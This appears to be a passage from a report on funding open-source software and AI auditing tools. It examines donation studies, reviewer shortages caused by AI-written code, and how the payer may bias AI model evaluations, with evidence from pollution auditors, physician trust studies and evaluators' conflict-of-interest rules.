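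Overney and colleagues followed 337 projects for nine months before and after their first donation to see whether donations changed the work. They counted changes to the code and measured how long maintainers took to close issues. Code changes had been slowly increasing before the first donation, but the increase did not last. The time to close issues had also been rising. It fell by roughly 30% at the first donation, based on a model estimate, and then started rising again as before. Projects with larger donations were somewhat more active, but money explained little of the difference between projects.

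These results are weak evidence about funding on the scale of a salary, because only 16 of the 337 projects received more than $10,000 in the nine months. Of 540 projects on Open Collective, 64% spent less than a quarter of what they received. Some may have been saving for a larger expense, while others may have had maintainers who didn't want to be paid.

A newer study partly confirms these findings. *An Analysis of Funding and Its Impact on Development Activities*, a 2026 technical report by Kimura, Nourry and Higo that has not been peer reviewed, linked Open Collective's payment records to code changes on GitHub. Activity typically rose until a project joined Open Collective and fell sharply afterwards. Projects may join when they are unusually busy, in which case some decline would follow anyway.

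Kimura and colleagues also divided 641 projects into thirds by the share of spending that went to software development. Over the two years around joining, activity grew by 6.1% in the top third and fell by 18.2% in the bottom third. This seems to support paying developers, but the middle third weakens that evidence. Activity there fell by only 3.6%, even though at least half of the projects spent nothing on development, like those in the bottom third. Something other than development spending must explain much of the gap between the middle and bottom thirds, and it could explain part of the top third's lead too.

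The researchers matched 456 people in the payment records to GitHub accounts. Almost 88% of them had contributed code to the project before their first payment, and only 3.5% started afterwards. More of the existing contributors reduced their code changes after being paid than increased them. Some may have spent the paid time reviewing other people's work, which a count of code changes leaves out.

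Donors may also get better service. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) cites earlier research on Eclipse, a family of programming tools, which found that donations shortened the response time to donors' own bug reports. A project's average response time can therefore improve even if people who don't donate wait as long as before.

### OpenRefine's search for grants

OpenRefine, a free tool for cleaning up messy data, needs about $140,000 a year, mostly for one developer and support role. OpenRefine's *Funding Opportunities 2025* (2025) describes how hard this modest sum had become to raise. The project's existing grant was due to end in December 2025. A new $25,000 commitment, about two months of its budget, would help it keep a minimal team until the end of April 2026.

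OpenRefine said many of its funding applications in 2024 and 2025 failed because competition had increased and funders had narrowed eligibility, often to Europe or AI. It also said that funders preferred "breakthroughs" to maintenance, and that one grant now rarely covered a full year of costs. OpenRefine is only one project, and it published this account during a fundraising campaign. It said talks with funders and leaders of other projects had led it to the same view, but it gave no figures for grants across the field.

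OpenRefine's maintainers responded by looking for large donors who wouldn't restrict their money to a particular project, and for universities that might employ a developer part-time. They also drafted a programme in which institutions would buy support instead of donating. A university department may find it easier to pay an invoice for software it relies on than to justify a gift.

An endowment could remove the yearly search for grants, but it takes a lot of capital. The Open Source Endowment, a US charity, invests donations and aims to spend about 5% of the fund each year. Its $758,000 fund would provide roughly $38,000 a year for all the projects it supports. At a 5% spending rate, OpenRefine alone would need $2.8 million invested, and Arcadia Impact's full team for Inspect Evals, which costs about $490,000 a year, would need nearly $10 million.

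### Machine-written code and the shortage of reviewers

Maintainers had too little time for reviews long before AI could write code. Since 2025, coding agents that can complete a whole programming task have made the shortage worse. Someone can ask an agent to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project and submit the result within minutes. The maintainer still has to work out what the change does, whether it solves a real problem and what else it might break. If each review takes an hour, eight such submissions fill a working day.

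GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." It reports that curl, a program for transferring data, ended its rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check. Ghostty, a terminal program, was moving to invitation-only contributions. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off.

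GitHub's post gives no count of machine-written contributions, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. But the company sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the harm they do. It also acknowledges that restrictions can keep out well-meaning newcomers.

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular active GitHub repositories and found 118 with rules about using AI in contributions. Of these, 78% allowed it and 22% discouraged it. About half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to take part, usually by checking the code and being able to explain it. Hora and Robbes searched mainly in standard guideline files, so they may have missed rules kept elsewhere.

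Most of these projects are trying to make contributors do more of the checking. This saves maintainers time only if contributors comply, and maintainers can't easily tell whether someone has read a change before sending it. Disclosing AI use can alert the reviewer to be careful, but it doesn't shorten the review. PyTorch's maintainers encourage using AI but warn that it can produce seriously flawed changes that look correct. The study covers projects' written rules, not the hours their maintainers spend, so it can't show which rules work best.

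Donors who pay for more new code may now make maintainers' work harder. Paying an experienced reviewer would help the maintainers, and Goupil already wanted companies to do this before coding agents were common.

### What carries over to auditing tools

Paying people who already know the code is likely to help auditing tools too. scikit-learn's funders did this for years, and the grants for Anthony Duong's work on Inspect produced useful features quickly. Small donations from users look much less promising, because even popular JavaScript packages usually received very little this way, and auditing tools have fewer users to ask.

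Funders' preference for new work also seems to extend to AI safety. None of the 21 AI safety awards with published descriptions was clearly for upkeep. OpenRefine's trouble came partly from funders' shift towards AI, but that shift may not help the maintainers of AI testing tools much.

scikit-learn's consortium would be harder to copy. Sifted reports 2.5 billion downloads, and the library's users include banks, retailers and music services. Most of them simply want it to work. Auditing tools have a smaller group of serious users, and some of the richest are AI developers whose own models the tools test. A rule against committees overriding maintainers would still be useful and costs nothing to adopt, but a tool with one main funder would find it harder to enforce.

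Funding delays also harm auditing tools more than general libraries like scikit-learn. Scikit-learn could wait 17 months for a grant and remain useful because a method for predicting house prices still works after OpenAI releases a new model. Inspect's developers put out about ten releases a month in mid-2026, partly to keep up with new models. If they had stopped for 17 months, people could still have run old tests on old models but would have had trouble testing many of the new ones.

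Counts of code changes mean something different for auditing tools than for older libraries. An older library may change less because it does its job well. An auditing tool that changes less may be falling behind AI companies' new interfaces, and one that changes constantly may only be keeping up with them.

It is less clear how much machine-written code will burden auditing tools. The projects with AI rules in Hora and Robbes' study had a median of 40,000 stars on GitHub, while Docent had 119, and less famous projects probably attract fewer casual contributions. But Inspect Evals restricted code to approved contributors in 2026, though its maintainers didn't say why. Checking each submission can also take more money and work. An AI agent can write the code for a new test in minutes, but somebody has to pay to run it on leading models and investigate any differences from the published scores.

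## Whether the payer affects an audit and the trust placed in it

The organisation that pays for an audit of an AI model might bias the tool, for example by leaving out tests that its own model would fail. It might also bias the people who run the tool and write the report. Outsiders' trust in the audit is a separate question, because they may doubt an honest report or believe a slanted one. Researchers in other fields have run experiments on paid auditors and on readers' trust, and AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules about money.

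### A neutral tool in a biased audit

Public code helps most against bias in the tool. Anyone can read Petri's scoring rubric. A rival that thinks a rule is unfair can change it in its own copy, run the test again and publish how the results differ. Allaire made a similar case for publishing Inspect, as did Transluce for its own tools.

But public code doesn't show what the maintainers decided not to build, such as any scenarios missing from Petri. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers whether governments, AI companies or third parties are best suited to develop tests. It describes a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, but also stresses how much information and skill the work takes. Excluding companies would remove a source of bias, but also much useful knowledge of their models.

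Even a neutral tool can produce a biased audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations and an evaluator runs ten of them. The chance that all ten look fine is 35%. If the evaluator runs the test three times and reports only the best result, the chance of a clean report rises to 72%, without any change to the tool's code. The evaluator could also test a version of the model with extra safeguards, or put the worst transcripts in an appendix that few people read.

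Readers can catch some of this if the evaluator publishes exactly what it did. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, promises to report which tests it ran, with which settings and on which versions of the model. It asks developers for versions without safety filters and publicly reports when its access was too limited. It also keeps some test tasks private, so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the tasks others have seen.

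Honest disagreement about methods makes bias harder to spot. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. If several settings are defensible, an evaluator can choose the one that suits the payer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

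In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

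- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

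The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid. Checking the readings might have made auditors honest even if they still depended on the plant for money, and a guaranteed fee without checks might have made them careless. Random assignment could also have caused much of the change, since auditors no longer had to please a plant to be hired again.

Plants paid their auditors openly, as part of the normal system, and the auditors still filed false reports. This suggests that knowing who pays is not enough to prevent false reporting.

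These results apply more to the people who run AI audits than to the software they use. An evaluator who hopes a developer will hire it again is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old system. But the experiment didn't test whether the maker of a pollution meter would adjust it to please a customer, which would be a closer parallel to a developer paying for Petri or Docent.

Open tools make one of the four changes easier to copy. A second team can download the same version of Inspect, rerun part of an audit and compare the results, if it can access the same model. But a score for "concerning" behaviour depends on the rubric and the judge model, so two honest teams can get different scores. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it was in Gujarat, where each factory chimney had a true level of emissions to measure.

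Random assignment would be harder to copy. Only a few organisations can test the newest models, so a developer would often get the evaluator it would have picked anyway. The Gujarat plants were also part of a regulatory system. The large American AI companies voluntarily promised in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and they can choose whom to let in.

Some proposals would copy the central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum raising the first money. Since the Forum is the developers' own association, this would separate evaluators from individual companies but not from the industry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting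 evaluators as separate problems. This division is sensible because a company can safely pay into a pool if it has no say in who gets the money.

### Doctors and drug company money

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) studied whether learning who paid for a clinical trial changes how much doctors trust it.

Kesselheim and colleagues gave 503 certified specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials, according to a catalogue copy of their abstract. The summaries described three trials of three drugs, all invented. The published results cover 269 of the specialists, or 53%, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, a 2012 commentary from the New England Journal of Medicine.

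The researchers randomly varied the trial quality and the funding disclosure in each summary. They made the quality high, medium or low by changing details such as the sample size, the number of patients who dropped out and the length of follow-up. The disclosure also had three versions, including one that named a drug company and one that named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

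Doctors recognised good methods, had more confidence in the better trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated the same methods as less rigorous, trusted the results less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Doctors had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM's summary of the study. In a press release published by Medical Xpress (2012), Kesselheim said that doctors marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trials were strong or weak.

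None of this shows that company money biases trials, because the trials were fictional and the doctors were reacting only to a line about funding. They also knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosures, so they may have paid more attention to the funder than they would at work. The doctors who didn't take part might have reacted differently.

If readers of AI audits react the same way, better methods will not fully make up for an unpopular payer. Improving Petri's documentation, for example, might increase trust in every audit that uses it, but readers would still trust an audit less if a developer had paid for it. The study partly supports Anthropic's hope that transferring Petri would make its results look more neutral, though the transfer would have that effect only if readers knew about it and believed that Anthropic was no longer paying.

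The doctors, however, learned who had funded a trial, not who had made the equipment used in it. Similarly, a journalist may ask who paid an evaluator without asking who maintains the evaluator's software. The funding of open tools may therefore matter mostly to specialists and competing developers, who have reason to look into it.

Researchers could adapt the design to AI fairly cheaply by giving officials and journalists the same audit report and randomly changing who they are told paid the evaluator and who paid for the tool. Varying the two separately would show whether readers care about the tool's funding, and whether publishing the code makes up for a payer they distrust.

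### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that test AI or study how to test it. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego. Transluce's head of governance chairs the forum, and SecureBio and METR helped develop its standard, AEF-1. These organisations know the practical difficulties well, but they also have reason to avoid rules that would cut off their own funding.

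Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critic of the forum, quotes or describes the clauses that deal with money and employment:

| Clause | Rule | Gap that Bak-Coleman sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer under test must not control the evaluator, financially or through its organisation | A competitor of that developer may control the evaluator |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest | Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
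| 2.4(3) | The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor owns in it | Disclosure is enough, so the stake itself can remain |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator must say whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question covers only current jobs, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

SecureBio has adopted AEF-1 and still asks some companies to cover its costs, so AEF-1 apparently allows evaluators to charge developers. SecureBio discloses these payments in its public reports and never lets them depend on the results. Developers see the reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it hide a bad result.

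Bak-Coleman gives an example of the gap in clause 2.4(5). In November 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. METR seems to have reported the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's assessment. Readers could therefore learn of the conflict, but only because METR disclosed more than the question required. Scientific journals often ask about the past as well. PNAS, for instance, covers the 48 months before submission.

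In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, OpenAI named the AI research company Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

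The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes firmer limits for evaluators who work inside AI companies. No frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings. The word "significant" is open to interpretation. The condition could, for example, bar Transluce from assessing a developer that had bought an expensive Docent installation, but perhaps not one with a small contract.

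These rules cover only evaluators and their staff, so an evaluator could satisfy every clause in the table while using a tool that the developer under test had designed and paid for. It would be easy to add a question about who funds the software and who can change its scoring rules.

Rules about money don't stop developers from pressuring evaluators in other ways. An evaluator may soften its report because it wants access to the next model, a problem that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't solve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluator's access, notes or records too tightly. Evaluators also need the company's staff to speak freely. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them believed it was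 because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also disputed one employee's account of a climate of fear.

### How METR, Epoch AI and AVERI handle independence

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its funding comes mainly from donations, along with a small contract from the EU AI Office, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* explains that it also turns away donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rule excludes likely donors, because people who work at those companies are often wealthy and interested in AI safety.

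One large exception is that METR uses "significant free tokens", or free use of AI models, from the companies it assesses. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt much of its work. METR would probably need the tokens even if it could pay for them, because it can't test a model without access to it. But free access saves METR money, and METR doesn't say how much in its description of its funding.

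METR also has a general test for conflicts of interest, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff should write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test covers situations that a checklist might miss, such as the job talks with Anthropic, but staff have to guess how outsiders would react.

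Bak-Coleman would apply the same test to donors. He argues that rich people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that passing money through a nonprofit doesn't necessarily remove their influence. The concern about trust is fair, but the connections he traces don't show that any donor changed a result. He acknowledges that his argument is about the field's structure and how it looks to the public, as well as actual influence.

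Epoch AI accepts more kinds of funding and publishes more about it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000, most with amounts and dates. About $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed amounts, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, so readers can't calculate each donor's share.

Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with, though it gives no amounts and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also says it spends any profit on its public research. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

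Among these projects, FrontierMath shows how a payer can affect what gets built. Epoch AI worked with OpenAI to develop this benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, which developers use to advertise their models. Mathematics got a detailed benchmark partly because a developer was interested in it, though OpenAI's involvement doesn't mean the problems favour its models. Publishing the code for running the test wouldn't reveal which other subjects had no such sponsor.

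Epoch AI also invests some of its money in chip and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio, so it benefits when the industry does well. This gives it little reason to favour one developer over another, but it might make some readers doubt its judgement about the industry as a whole. Epoch AI discloses these investments, which lets readers take them into account.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI employees, wants outside auditors to have much deeper access than they do now. They can typically use only a model's public interface and rarely see its training data or documentation. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour and access to information. They also propose four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to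 continuous checks that should work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor.

An audit's credibility depends only partly on the auditor's financial independence from the developer. An auditor with no financial ties can still miss a serious problem if the developer keeps the relevant records private. Deeper access would help, but it would also make the auditor more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

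### What strict rules cost

The main objection to strict rules is that small nonprofits can't afford to follow them. METR's founder, Barnes, says it has to compete with AI companies for staff who understand the latest safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Tech Policy Press calls charitable funding for independent assessments unpredictable and insufficient.

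METR can pay competitive salaries without developers' money because it has attracted large donors. A project like Inspect Evals has fewer funding options. A rule like METR's would have barred Inspect Evals from taking the 40% of its bridge grant that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind directed, although the money wasn't his or his employer's. Users would have waited longer for bug fixes to guard against a fairly remote risk.

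Disclosing conflicts of interest and having people with conflicts leave decisions to others cost much less. Bak-Coleman points out that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a relevant company discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. An AI evaluator could do the same with some paperwork and an extra reviewer.

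An extra reviewer can still be hard to find, and when only a handful of people have the right skills, excluding one may delay a report until after the model's release. Disclosing every tie might also make an evaluator look worse than one that says nothing, since Kesselheim and colleagues found that company sponsorship lowered trust regardless of a trial's quality. This is a good reason to require disclosure from everyone.

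The Gujarat experiment also suggests that disclosing who pays is not enough when the payer chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work. Organisations that judge a developer's models therefore have the strongest reason to refuse that developer's money. People who maintain an open tool have less reason to refuse it, because outsiders can inspect each change and run the software themselves.

For a tool like Petri, a maintainer with ties to a developer could still fix crashes and add support for new models, but leave changes to the scenarios and scoring to colleagues or outside reviewers. Petri's rubric has barely grown since the first release, so there might be few scoring changes to review.
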